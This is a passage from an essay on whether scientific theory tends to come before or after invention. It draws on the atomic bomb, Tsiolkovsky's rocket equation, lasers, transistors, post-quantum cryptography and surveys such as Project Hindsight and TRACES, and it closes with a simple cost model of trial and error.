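The modern critical mass is about 46 kilograms, according to Reed, or 77 times the 1940 figure. Reed attributes the difference to the cross-section. Its modern value is about 1.24 barns, an eighth of what Frisch and Peierls assumed, and the error has a large effect because the critical mass varies with the inverse cube of the cross-section. With the modern cross-section and density, their formula gives about 190 kilograms. That is four times too high, mainly because they ignored scattering, in which neutrons bounce off nuclei without splitting them. A bouncing neutron takes longer to escape and has more chances to cause a fission, so ignoring scattering raised their estimate and partly offset the error in the cross-section.

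Physicists still disagree about how reasonable the guess was. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) calls both assumptions physically wrong and says that the assumed cross-section was twenty times the known value. Pearson (2024), in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, calls the result a gross underestimate but considers the assumed cross-section of 10 barns reasonable for the time. Pearson's view seems more accurate, because nobody had yet separated enough uranium-235 to measure it with fast neutrons, and a known value for ordinary uranium would mostly have described uranium-238.

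The conclusion held despite the error because Frisch and Peierls needed to show only that an aircraft could carry the bomb. Bombers of the period could lift several tonnes, so even 190 kilograms of uranium would have been light enough. The error had a far greater effect on production time. They sketched a separation plant with about 100,000 tubes that would yield 100 grams of nearly pure uranium-235 a day. At that rate, one kilogram would take ten days, but 46 kilograms would take 15 months. Their method, which separated a uranium gas between a hot and a cold surface, turned out not to work for that gas, and the Americans later used others.

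Frisch and Peierls made several other good predictions. They expected a blast equal to 1,000 tons of dynamite that would probably cover the centre of a big city, and they warned that wind and rain would spread deadly radioactive material. They also proposed keeping the uranium in two pieces, each too small to explode, and bringing them together quickly. A British committee built on their work, raised the estimate of the uranium needed to about 11 kilograms, and reported in the summer of 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Reed writes that this report significantly influenced the American programme.

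### The reactor and the two bombs

Fermi's team in Chicago started the first reactor, which used ordinary uranium and slow neutrons, on December 2, 1942. Frisch and Peierls had thought it "fairly certain" that a mixture of ordinary uranium and water could not sustain a chain reaction. Fermi instead used very pure graphite, which absorbs far fewer neutrons than water. He spaced the uranium in lumps so that neutrons slowed down in the graphite, away from the uranium-238 that would have captured them.

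Fermi knew from theory that he had to calculate the ratio of neutrons in one generation to neutrons in the generation before. If the ratio is above one, the reaction grows. But the ratio depended on impurities and on the exact arrangement of the pile, and a one per cent difference could determine whether the pile worked. His team therefore built about thirty smaller piles that could not sustain a reaction, measured how the number of neutrons fell off in each, and used the results to predict how large a working reactor had to be. The full pile started within about one layer of the predicted height.

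The Americans then built two kinds of bomb. One used uranium-235 and worked much as the memorandum had proposed, with a gun that fired one piece of uranium into another. Physicists had measured the uranium and tested the gun separately. They trusted the design and had only enough uranium-235 for one bomb, so they didn't test the complete weapon before an American aircraft dropped it on Hiroshima on August 6, 1945.

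The other bomb used plutonium, which reactors make from uranium-238. In 1944 Emilio Segrè's group at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory, found that plutonium from a reactor gives off many more stray neutrons than the first samples had. These would start the reaction before the gun had brought the pieces together, and the bomb would fizzle. The designers had to abandon the gun and instead surround a ball of plutonium with explosives that squeezed it inwards from all sides at once. They did not trust their calculations for this design, so they tested it in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, notes that the scientists' forecasts of the yield varied widely and that some expected complete failure. In a betting pool, the guesses ran from zero to 45,000 tons of TNT. The actual yield was about 25,000 tons.

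Korzekwa's survey found that the first version of a new technology is almost always of little practical use, and the atomic bomb is his clearest exception. Its designers solved the practical problems before they tested anything, because the work was secret and rushed and materials were scarce. Theory made this possible, since it is hard to see how anyone could have found the bomb by trial and error.

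### Tsiolkovsky's rocket

In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a schoolteacher in the Russian town of Kaluga, published a calculation of what it would take to reach space. It relied on Newton's laws of motion and the heat that different fuels release, and required no new discovery in physics.

A rocket moves by throwing gas backwards. If it has mass m and throws out a small mass dm at speed v_e, it gains speed v_e × dm/m. The same kilogram of gas adds more speed near the end of the burn, because the rocket is lighter by then. Adding up all the gains while the mass falls from m0 at launch to m1 when the fuel runs out gives the rocket equation:

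Δv = v_e × ln(m0/m1)

where Δv is the total gain in speed and ln is the natural logarithm. To find the mass ratio a journey needs, turn the equation round:

m0/m1 = e^(Δv/v_e)

Because of the exponential, a rocket with slow exhaust needs far more propellant. A satellite in low orbit travels at 7.8 kilometres per second, and a rocket loses about 1.6 more to gravity and air resistance on the way up, so Δv is about 9.4 kilometres per second. The table shows what a single-stage rocket needs to reach this.

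| Fuel | Exhaust speed (km/s) | Mass ratio to reach orbit | Share of launch mass that is not fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder, in a good rocket | 1.0 | 12,000 | 0.008% |
| Gunpowder, if all its heat became motion | 2.4 | 50 | 2% |
| Liquid hydrogen and oxygen, in a modern engine | 4.4 | 8.5 | 12% |

With gunpowder, a 12-tonne rocket would have one kilogram left for its casing, nozzle and cargo. Even a perfect gunpowder engine would leave only 2 per cent of the rocket's mass, too little for a casing that could hold the powder. Hydrogen and oxygen leave 12 per cent, which is difficult but plausible. Tsiolkovsky did not have these engine figures, so he worked from the heat of combustion. His estimate of hydrogen's exhaust speed, 5.7 kilometres per second, was about 30 per cent too high because no engine turns all its heat into motion. As in the memorandum, the error did not change the conclusion.

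Forty-one years later, in June 1944, a German V-2 became the first rocket to reach space. It burned alcohol with liquid oxygen, and the rocket that launched Sputnik into orbit in 1957 burned kerosene. Tsiolkovsky was right that liquid fuels would work, but engineers reached orbit without hydrogen, which they first used in flight in the 1960s. His case against gunpowder did not apply to every solid fuel. In 1961, an American rocket with four solid-fuelled stages put a satellite into orbit. Its fuel was much better than gunpowder, and it dropped each empty stage so that the next did not have to carry it.

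*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, uses Tsiolkovsky to argue that people can usefully study technologies that nobody can yet build. It also cites the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who proposed relaying radio and television through three satellites above the equator about 19 years before this became possible. Epoch AI concedes that it picked examples to suit its point and that the failures might look much worse. It adds that this kind of work can show that a technology is possible, which is easier than forecasting when it will arrive. The rocket equation gave no date. Few people outside Russia read Tsiolkovsky's paper, so it did not start a programme, and Robert Goddard in America and Hermann Oberth in Germany worked out the same theory independently.

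### Lasers, radio, computers and transistors

Einstein found the principle of the laser in 1917 while working out how atoms and light could reach a common temperature. His calculation required a process nobody had seen, in which light of the right frequency can make a high-energy atom emit more light of the same frequency in the same direction. If more atoms are in the high-energy state than in the low one, a weak beam grows stronger as it passes through them. Charles Townes's group at Columbia University first amplified microwaves this way in 1954, with a device they named the maser. Townes and Arthur Schawlow explained in 1958 how to do the same with light, and Theodore Maiman built the first laser in 1960.

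The competitors did not know from theory which material to use. Korzekwa reports that few of them expected Maiman's design to work. He used a ruby, and published measurements had suggested that rubies wasted nearly all the energy put into them, but Maiman repeated the measurements and found that they wasted little. Unlike the bomb, the first laser was weak, and its spot was too faint to photograph for publication.

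In *Invention*, a chapter of his book *The Shock of the Old*, the historian David Edgerton calls the laser a poor example of academic research leading to technology, because the US military guided and stimulated the work. He counts atomic weapons as a good example. His objection concerns who directed the research and does not change the order of events, since stimulated emission was described in theory 37 years before the maser was built.

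Theory also predicted radio waves before anyone produced them. In 1865 the Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell published equations for electricity and magnetism which implied that electromagnetic waves could travel through empty space. He calculated their speed from electrical measurements and found that it matched the speed of light. Heinrich Hertz produced and detected such waves between 1886 and 1888 while testing Maxwell's theory, but saw no practical use for them. Guglielmo Marconi began sending messages with them in 1895, and in 1901 he reported a signal from across the Atlantic. Theorists had expected the waves to travel in straight lines and miss a receiver so far around the curve of the Earth. In 1902 Arthur Kennelly and Oliver Heaviside each proposed that an electrified layer of the upper atmosphere reflects them. Claude Shannon did not publish his information theory, which gives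 the maximum rate at which a noisy channel can carry messages without error, until 1948.

In 1936 Alan Turing, a mathematician at Cambridge, described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. He showed that a single such machine could do the work of any other if its tape began with a description of that machine. This is the idea of a general-purpose computer running a program. British codebreakers had an electronic machine, Colossus, working by early 1944, and the American ENIAC ran in 1945. In June 1948 a computer in Manchester ran the first program stored in electronic memory.

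Turing's paper came before the first programmable computers, but the engineers who built them may not have needed it. Konrad Zuse built a programmable computer from telephone relays in Berlin in 1941 without knowing of the paper, and ENIAC's designers were trying to speed up the calculation of artillery tables. John von Neumann, who wrote the most influential early description of a stored-program computer, did know Turing's work, but historians disagree about how much he took from it.

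With semiconductors, the order depends on the device. Edgerton writes that "solid-state devices existed before solid-state physics", referring to devices like the crystal detectors in early radios. In 1874 the German physicist Ferdinand Braun noticed that some crystals let current through more easily in one direction than the other. From about 1906 radio listeners used this effect to pick up signals, poking a crystal with a fine wire until they found a spot that worked. Nobody could explain the effect until physicists used quantum mechanics to describe how electrons move in solids, which Alan Wilson did for semiconductors in 1931.

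Theory predicted the junction transistor before it was built, but not the first working transistor. In 1945 William Shockley, at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, calculated that an electric field should control the current through a thin layer of semiconductor, but an experiment to test this failed. His colleague John Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the surface were blocking the field. While investigating this, Bardeen and Walter Brattain made the first working transistor in December 1947, which was a different device from the one Shockley had planned. Within weeks Shockley worked out the theory of a sturdier type, the junction transistor, which his colleagues built in 1950.

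Given these dates, radio does not belong on LeCun's list, and the computer is a weaker example. Radio came before information theory but after Maxwell's equations, without which nobody would have looked for radio waves in the 1880s. The computer came before computer science was a university subject but after the mathematical theory of what a computer can do. His other examples hold, with the reservations already given about the steam engine and the airplane. For example, Dutch spectacle-makers were selling telescopes in 1608, three years before Johannes Kepler explained how their two lenses work together.

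### Quantum computers and encryption

Theory can also predict a threat before anyone can carry it out. In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, showed that a quantum computer could break the encryption that protected most private communication. No quantum computer existed then, and none made public since is large enough to do it.

RSA, the best-known of these systems, relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is very hard. Shor turned factoring into a problem about repeating patterns. To factor 15, for example, one can divide successive powers of a chosen number, such as 7, by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the pattern has length 4. Raising 7 to half that length gives 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor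 5.

For a number with hundreds of digits, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. It can prepare a combination of very many powers, then make the possible answers interfere like waves so that the wrong pattern lengths mostly cancel and the right one stands out. The number of steps then grows only as a modest power of the number of digits. A similar method breaks elliptic-curve encryption, the other main kind that Shor's algorithm threatens.

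Theory also gave a rough idea of how large a quantum computer must be to break encryption. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a standard 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million imperfect qubits running for eight hours. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to fewer than one million qubits, with a run of less than a week. Cryptographers can compare these estimates with the sizes of the machines that companies announce.

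Replacing vulnerable encryption cannot safely wait until a quantum computer arrives, because spies can store encrypted messages now and read them later. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began looking for replacements in 2016 and released the first three standards in August 2024, according to NCCoE's *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. That was thirty years after Shor's result. Two of the three, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA signs documents and software. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, reports that most web servers and browsers, including Chrome and Safari, already support ML-KEM, and that signatures have been slower to change because breaking them later would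 not expose old messages.

*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner et al., 2026), published in October, sets out NIST's final plan for the transition. According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), the plan deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030. Reports of the American government's own deadline differ. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order moved it from 2035 to 2030. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports in more detail that the most important systems must change their key exchange by 2030 and their signatures by 2031, and that agencies have until 2035 to finish.

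On November 30, 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a new quantum attack on structured lattices, which NIST's standards use because their repeating pattern makes them efficient. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from a panel of cryptographers who saw the results in advance, finds that the attack does not threaten the standards at present. The attack gains an advantage only as each structured part of the lattice grows very large, but the standards fix that size at 256 and add more parts for more security. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions. CIRG expects others to improve the attack, and recommends continuing the move to the new standards because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far less work. NIST (2026) said on December 3 that it had assessed Anthropic's results and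 "remains confident" in its standards. It also told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the transition.

The older systems may have a separate problem. On December 2, three US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use but do not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The agencies did not name the algorithms. The next day, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a new and valid discovery unrelated to the lattice work (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Its technology chief would not say whether the threat involves quantum computers. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda infers from the American advice that common 256-bit elliptic curves are broken or badly weakened. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the choices Valsorda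 found suspicious had already appeared in earlier guidance.

Shor's algorithm showed thirty years ago how to break these systems with a quantum computer. If the new discovery works on ordinary computers, Shor's algorithm did not predict it, but the preparations for quantum attacks still help. According to Martin, post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 per cent of British internet traffic.

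## What do surveys of many inventions show?

Examples can show that inventions have come both before and after their theories, but not how often each order occurs. Anyone who knows some history of technology can make a convincing list for either side. LeCun named five machines that he thought came before their theories, and a list of the opposite cases could start with the rocket, the laser and radio. Even if theory came first in only one invention out of twenty, a history of 200 inventions would contain about ten such cases, twice as many as LeCun offered for his side.

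The way people come across examples also creates bias. Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* explains that asking why an invention took so long is interesting only when it took abnormally long. Writers have asked this about the wheel, the bicycle, the cotton gin and the threshing machine, and a reader of only those essays might conclude that people usually overlook good ideas for centuries. Cases where theory came first are better documented because theorists publish. We can date Tsiolkovsky's calculation exactly, but most of what Newcomen knew was lost when he died.

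A survey can avoid some of this by choosing cases according to a rule and then counting. The result still depends heavily on the rule, as the drug-discovery counts showed, and the results of two American surveys from the 1960s differed even more widely. Researchers have since tried two other approaches, one using millions of patents and the other using an AI model's estimates of when each invention first became possible.

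### Project Hindsight

The US Department of Defense spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963, and in the mid-1960s it wanted to know what it had got for the money. It sent teams of scientists and engineers to study 20 recent weapons and pieces of equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a torpedo, a howitzer, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, is the final report on their work.

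Each team compared a weapon with the one it replaced and looked for science or technology that the older weapon had not used. They asked the designers where each idea had come from, then asked the people the designers named, and so on until they reached the originator. They called each new idea, together with the work that first tested it, an "event". The new howitzer, for example, was light enough for a helicopter to carry and had about 40 per cent more range than the old one. Five to seven events accounted for the improvement, and much of it came from one of them, a better steel. Going from the first Minuteman missile to the second took about 50 events.

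The teams documented 710 events and classed 91 per cent of them as technology and 9 per cent as science. Nearly all the scientists had been working on a problem they knew somebody needed to solve. Only 0.3 per cent of the events, about two of the 710, came from "undirected" research, which scientists do mainly to extend knowledge.

The investigators' account of what the scientific events contributed bears more directly on LeCun's claim. In all 20 systems they found only two cases, the transistor (with its relatives) and the thermal battery, where recent science had suggested a fundamentally different way of doing something. Otherwise science had mostly explained things that engineers were already using. Radar engineers had trouble extracting information from their signals, which led to research on the theory of filters and then to much better radars. Noisy torpedo propellers led to research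 on cavitation, the formation of bubbles in fast-moving water, and then to quieter propellers. The report calls this kind of science a "mop-up" effort, done when engineers had a technology that worked fairly well but didn't know in detail how or why.

Engineers often did not even have the practical knowledge they needed when they started. For at least three of the systems, the department approved development after being assured that the necessary science and technology already existed. The dates of the events showed that these assurances were wrong. About 41 per cent of the events for the Lance missile, and about 60 per cent for the second Minuteman, came after development began. Designers had extrapolated from earlier weapons, and they had to do new research wherever the extrapolation was too optimistic.

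### What Hindsight left out

The teams did not trace ideas very far back. If the older weapon had used a cruder form of some technology, they stopped at the date of that weapon, which was usually after 1945. For science, they accepted some events from as early as 1935. A Hindsight team could therefore count the transistor but not Alan Wilson's 1931 quantum theory of semiconductors, which the transistor's inventors had learned. According to the report, people who knew no wave mechanics or electron theory would hardly have invented the transistor.

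The definition of technology was also broad. It included theoretical analysis, and measurements of how materials or equipment behave, if a designer needed the results, so the Wright brothers' wind-tunnel tables would count as technology. The 91 per cent therefore includes a good deal of careful investigation and is not the share of trial and error.

Every event counted equally, so the transistor had the same weight as a new method of welding. The investigators defended this by arguing that a transistor would be of little use in a missile's computer if the other components were still large and unreliable. That is a fair point about a single missile, but equal weighting doesn't account for how many other machines a discovery makes possible.

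Other weaknesses are less serious than they look. Each team had only about three months to study a system, and the 710 events were perhaps a third to a half of what a longer study would have found. But when two teams studied the same torpedo separately, the team with the larger sample found about 90 per cent of the other's events, and the two samples had much the same mix of funding, costs and laboratories. A different team following the same rules would therefore probably have reached similar percentages. The investigators did not study failed weapons systematically, partly because failure is hard to define in research. The Navaho missile, for example, never entered service, but it produced guidance systems, computers and rocket engines that later missiles used.

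The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering reported that undirected research could take 20 years or more to be used in a weapon, compared with a median of nine years for research directed at a problem. But it said that undirected science had been "of immense value" over 50 years or more.

### TRACES and the longer view

The US National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, commissioned its own study. The IIT Research Institute in Chicago published the results in 1968 as *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science*, known as TRACES. Its investigators chose five civilian innovations and traced their origins, in some cases back a century or more. The five were the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, the magnetic ceramics called ferrites, and matrix isolation, a way of trapping short-lived molecules in frozen gas for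 study.

About 70 per cent of the events were "non-mission" research, done to gain knowledge without an application in mind. Another 20 per cent were research with a particular use in view, and 10 per cent were development. The non-mission events were most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation, about as far back as Hindsight's teams looked. The other two kinds were most frequent in the last ten years before the innovation.

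We can estimate how much the time window matters by shortening the one that TRACES used. Ten years before an innovation, about 90 per cent of the non-mission research was already complete. Of every 100 events, then, 70 were non-mission, but only 7 of those fell in the last ten years. If all 30 of the other events fell in that decade, the share of non-mission research in it was:

7/(7 + 30) ≈ 19 per cent

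If only half of them did, the share was 7/22, or about 32 per cent. The figure from the same histories is therefore 70 per cent over the long run but between a fifth and a third over the last decade.

The window does not explain everything, because a fifth is still far more than Hindsight's 0.3 per cent. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of cases and the labels. Hindsight's teams counted only what a new weapon added to an old one, while TRACES started from things that had no close predecessor. The two surveys could also label the same work differently. Hindsight treated research as directed if it was clearly part of a larger programme coordinated by an agency with a practical mission. The work of a physicist who was curious about magnetism, but who worked in a Navy programme, could therefore be "directed" in Hindsight and "non-mission" in TRACES.

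TRACES has its own weaknesses. It covers only five innovations, and the people who chose them could have chosen five others that owed less to science. Tracing an invention back for a century also raises the problem of which earlier work to count. The electron microscope can resolve very fine detail because electrons behave as waves with a very short wavelength, as Louis de Broglie proposed in 1924. Any history of the instrument would naturally include de Broglie. But Ernst Ruska, who built the first one with Max Knoll in Berlin in 1931, recalled in his Nobel lecture that he had not known of the wave theory when they began. He had relied on Hans Busch's 1926 demonstration that a magnetic coil can focus electrons as a lens focuses light. Busch's result was enabling knowledge for the microscope, while de Broglie's explained how good the microscope could become. Counting both as earlier research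 hides this distinction.

### Millions of patents

In *The Dual Frontier* (2017), Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, and Mohammad Ahmadpoor, a postdoctoral researcher there, used citations to link 4.8 million US patents and 32 million scientific papers, rather than choosing cases by hand. Patents have to list relevant earlier work, called prior art, which is usually other patents but sometimes papers.

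They measured each patent's distance from science as the smallest number of citations needed to get from the patent to a paper. A patent that cites a paper directly is at distance one. If a patent on a bicycle brake cites no papers but cites a patent on a brake-pad material, which in turn cites a paper on friction, the brake patent is at distance two.

Of all the patents, 61 per cent linked back to a paper through citations, directly or indirectly, and were usually two to four steps away from it. Of the papers that had been cited at least once, 80 per cent linked forward to a patent. One of the two researchers is quoted in Kellogg Insight, their business school's magazine, as finding more widespread links than expected. Patents that cited papers directly also tended to have more influence on later patents. This fits the idea that science matters most for the more important inventions but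 doesn't prove it, because companies may choose citations more carefully for patents they expect to be valuable.

A citation shows that the paper existed before the patent and that someone thought it was relevant. Patent lawyers and government examiners also add citations, to settle what is new in the invention and how much the patent can legally cover, so an inventor may never have read a paper that the patent cites. The paper also may not contain a theory. It might report a measurement, a laboratory method or an earlier device, so the 61 per cent measures links to published research of any kind.

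Long citation chains are even weaker evidence. If only half of all citations reflect real influence, a chain of three would reflect unbroken influence only one time in eight. Many patents have several routes back to science, which improves the odds, but a connection at distance four may show little more than that someone in the patent's field once read a scientific paper.

Patents can also depend on science they don't cite. An engineer who uses Maxwell's equations learned them from a textbook and has no reason to cite the 1865 paper. The data also include no papers from before 1945. Some of the 39 per cent of patents with no link to science therefore likely depend on science that is older than the data or too familiar to cite. Others may be improvements that needed no science. Patents are also an unrepresentative sample of inventions, since most cover small changes and some important inventors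 never apply for one.

### When did each invention become possible?

In 2026, Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter *Construction Physics*, tried to date when inventions first became possible. He gave Claude, Anthropic's AI model, a list of 190 major inventions, and it produced dates for 166 of them. This meant identifying what each invention required and which requirement arrived last. In Potter's results, the last requirement was a technology, such as a component or a material, far more often than a piece of science.

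Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) argues that most of the inventions it considers could not have come much earlier than they did, and presents this as reassuring. The airplane, for example, needed an engine that was powerful for its weight. Such engines appeared around 1880, so powered flight became feasible in the late 1880s at the earliest, only about 15 years before the Wrights achieved it.

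This example also shows that the estimated delay depends on what counts as a requirement. In 1900 inventors had light engines but still did not know how to control an aircraft. Dating the earliest possible airplane to the late 1880s assumes that an inventor of that time could have worked out control and made the Wrights' measurements without waiting for anyone else. That is reasonable if the question is when a well-equipped genius might have succeeded. But if we count the control system as a separate requirement, the airplane arrived almost as soon as it could.

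Historians who have spent years studying a single machine can disagree about what it required. Cohen and Howes, for example, disagree about whether the steam engine could have been built before the science of the vacuum. Such disputes don't show up when an AI model gives only one date and one limiting factor. The model was also trained on the same histories everyone else reads, so it may well repeat mistakes that are common in them. Its dates are better evidence about the general pattern than about any particular machine.

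Potter found that the gap between when an invention became possible and when it was made narrowed after 1900. There are good reasons to expect this, since more people were inventing things for a living, news of useful components travelled faster, and companies had laboratories to exploit them. But part of the narrowing may be an artefact. A list made in 2026 cannot include something that became possible in 1990 but that nobody will think of until 2050. The list therefore includes only those recently possible inventions that people were quick to make, whereas people have had more than three centuries to think of something that became possible in 1700.

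There must also be exceptions in the other direction. People had bottles, corks and boiling water long before Appert used them to preserve food, so neither science nor technology held canning back the way the lack of a light engine held back the airplane. Canning still needed someone with a reason to spend years on the problem.

### Lining up the definitions

The four surveys seem to contradict one another mainly because their authors counted different things.

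| Survey | Starting point | How far back | What the authors counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Hindsight | 20 weapons and other systems | About 20 years | New ideas that the previous system lacked | 91% technology, 9% science |
| TRACES | 5 civilian innovations | A century or more | Research and development leading to the innovation | About 70% non-mission research |
| Ahmadpoor and Jones | 4.8 million US patents | Papers since 1945 | Chains of citations | 61% lead back to a paper |
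| Potter | 190 major inventions | To the last missing requirement | What limited the date | Technology far more often than science |

The four surveys agree fairly well that the last thing an inventor needed was usually another piece of technology, and that the relevant science came earlier. Hindsight's teams looked at the recent past and found mostly technology. The investigators for TRACES found mostly science, but most of it came more than ten years before the innovation. A typical patent that can be traced to a paper is linked to it through one or more other patents. Potter's last requirement was usually a component or a material, which may itself have depended on older science. This agreement carries some weight because the methods are so different. But all four surveys began with inventions that somebody had actually made, so they can't be used to estimate how often good science led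 to no invention, or how often people tried for years to build something and failed for lack of a theory.

Three of the surveys do not directly address LeCun's claim, because it is about explanatory theory and they counted prior research or requirements. A patent can cite ten papers and still describe a device that nobody can explain. Only Hindsight's teams recorded what the science was for, and they found that recent science usually explained technology that engineers already had. This supports LeCun's claim as it applies to theories of particular devices, at least for American weapons of the 1950s and 1960s.

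The engineers in Hindsight often used theory, but most of it was not recent. Fewer than 16 per cent of the study's technology events drew on science from after 1935. The rest applied the great theories of the nineteenth century, came from empirical research, or needed no scientific explanation. The investigators remarked that counting every use of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations or Ohm's law would have given a total far larger than the number of recent events.

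## Why does trial and error sometimes get there before theory?

Trial and error involves many failures, so it usually gets there before theory only when each failure takes little time, money or material. The Wright brothers found good wings by testing dozens of small ones in their wind tunnel. The designers of the first uranium bomb had to rely on calculation because they had enough material for only one bomb.

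### The cost of a search

Suppose each test costs c and has a chance p of finding a design that works. On average it takes 1/p tests to find one, just as it takes six rolls of a die to get a six. Trial and error therefore costs:

c/p

Someone else spends T on developing a theory first. The theory does not pick out the right design, but it raises the chance of success on each test to q. The total is then:

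T + c/q

Developing a theory first takes less effort than trial and error when T, the effort of developing it, is less than c × (1/p − 1/q), the expected effort of the failed tests it avoids. Here c is the effort per test, and p and q are the chances that a test succeeds without and with the theory.

As a hypothetical example, suppose one design in 1,000 works, and a theory that costs $1 million to develop would raise a design's chance of working to one in ten.

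| Cost of one test | Trial and error | Theory first |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100,000 | $1,001,000 |
| $1,010 | About $1,010,000 | About $1,010,000 |
| $1 million | $1 billion | $11 million |

Trial and error costs a tenth as much as theory when each test costs $100, but about ninety times as much when each test costs $1 million. The break-even point also depends on what share of designs would work. If one design in 20 works instead of one in 1,000, trial and error stays cheaper until a test costs $100,000.

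The same formulas apply to time, which determines who finishes first. Suppose the theory takes five years. Someone who tests one design a day will finish before the theorist on average, in less than three years. At one test a month, the search would take 83 years, while the theorist would finish in under six. A hundred people testing in parallel could cut the 83 years to less than one, at about the same total cost. Luck also matters, since there is a 37 per cent chance that the first 1,000 tests will all fail and about a 10 per cent chance that at least one of the first 105 will succeed.

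The model exaggerates the cost of trial and error because it treats every test as a fresh guess, whereas builders learn from failures. It also assumes that anyone can buy a theory, but Newcomen could not have bought a theory of heat in 1712 at any price. In other cases the theory already exists, as Maxwell's did for the radar engineers in Project Hindsight. T is then little more than the cost of reading a textbook, and theory helps even when tests are cheap.

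### Clear results

*Why Some Sciences Achieve More Rapid Progress* (Spescha, 2026) argues that tests need to be fast, cheap and easy to run in parallel, and that their results need to be true, stable and detailed enough to show how far a trial fell short. A serious weakness in any of these slows progress or stops it. Waiting times differ widely between fields. A programmer can learn almost instantly whether a change to an algorithm helped, while a chemist may wait hours or days, and a medical researcher may wait years for the results of a randomised trial.

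Thomas Edison's search for a light bulb met most of these conditions. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Navigating the Technology Landscape of Innovation*, his laboratory tried about 1,000 combinations of filament material, vacuum pressure, voltage and bulb shape. It judged each by how long the bulb stayed lit.

Drug companies can test huge numbers of compounds on cells, but the results are much less clear because cells in a dish are a poor model of a sick person. Suppose that one compound in 1,000 works, and that a cell test passes every working compound along with 1 per cent of the useless ones. Of 1,000 compounds, about 11 will pass, and ten of those will be useless. If only a clinical trial can tell them apart, the search requires about 11 clinical trials, however cheap the cell test is.

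Computer simulation can make tests cheaper without making their results less clear. In the 1980s, chip designers could not work out how enlarging the cache (a small store of fast memory) would affect a processor running complicated software, so they simulated the alternatives. MIT Sloan Management Review credits this work with raising the annual improvement in microprocessors from 35 to 55 per cent. A simulation needs an accurate account of how the parts behave. The chip designers had one, and used trial and error only to learn how the whole processor behaved. Developers of neural networks can test ideas in small, cheap training runs instead of simulations.

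### Parts that affect one another

Suppose a machine has ten parts, each of which comes in four versions. If the parts don't affect one another, a builder can find the best version of each in turn, with at most 40 tests. If the right version of each part depends on all the others, there are 4¹⁰ (1,048,576) combinations, and perhaps only one works. Engineers call such parts tightly coupled. In semiconductors, for example, an impurity of ten parts in a billion can change silicon's electrical resistance by a factor of more than 10,000.

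Fleming and Sorenson (2004), in *Science as a map in technological search*, used patents to test whether science helps inventors more in such cases, and found that it helps most when they try to combine highly coupled components. They measured coupling by how freely earlier inventors had combined the same components with others, and an invention's usefulness by how often later patents cited it. The finding fits the cost model, because coupling lowers p and so blind search takes more trials, but it doesn't show whether the science or the invention came first.

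MIT Sloan Management Review illustrates the same research with a climber in fog who always walks uphill. On a single mountain like Mount Fuji, this rule leads to the summit. In the Alps, it leads to the top of a minor hill, with higher peaks hidden across a valley. Cornish engineers were in this position when they dropped Woolf's two-cylinder engine. They would have seen the benefit of a second cylinder only if they had also raised the steam pressure.

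Fleming and Sorenson propose that science helps inventors in three ways: it leads them more directly to useful combinations, rules out fruitless paths, and gives them a reason to continue after failures. Work at the Lord Corporation, an American company, is an example of ruling out a path. In the 1980s the company was trying to make a damper, a device that absorbs motion, whose stiffness could change on command. It used fluids that thicken in an electric field until one of its engineers, Dave Carlson, calculated that even the best possible version would be impractical. In the model's terms, p was close to zero, so no number of tests would have helped. The company switched to fluids that respond to magnetic fields, which led to adjustable shock absorbers and earthquake dampers for buildings.

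Theory can also give researchers a reason to persist. David Wong, at the drug company Eli Lilly, had a theory about how brain cells take up serotonin, a chemical messenger. Because of that theory, he kept working on a family of compounds that had already disappointed, and the work led to Prozac.

The inkjet printer is a less clear-cut example. IBM, Xerox and others had spent millions of dollars on inkjet printing without getting a reliable product. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, Hewlett-Packard succeeded only because it understood the physics of superheated liquids. But in the same account, a technician, John Vaught, made the initial breakthrough, and his colleagues later read the journals on how bubbles form. The science seems to have made the printer reliable rather than inspired it.

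A later paper, *Standing on the shoulders of science* (Watzinger, Krieger and Schnitzer, 2021), also found that patents building directly on science were more valuable, worth 26 per cent more on average than patents in the same technology with no connection to science. This does not show that science caused the difference, since companies may put their scientists on projects they already expect to be valuable.

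### Why early successes stall

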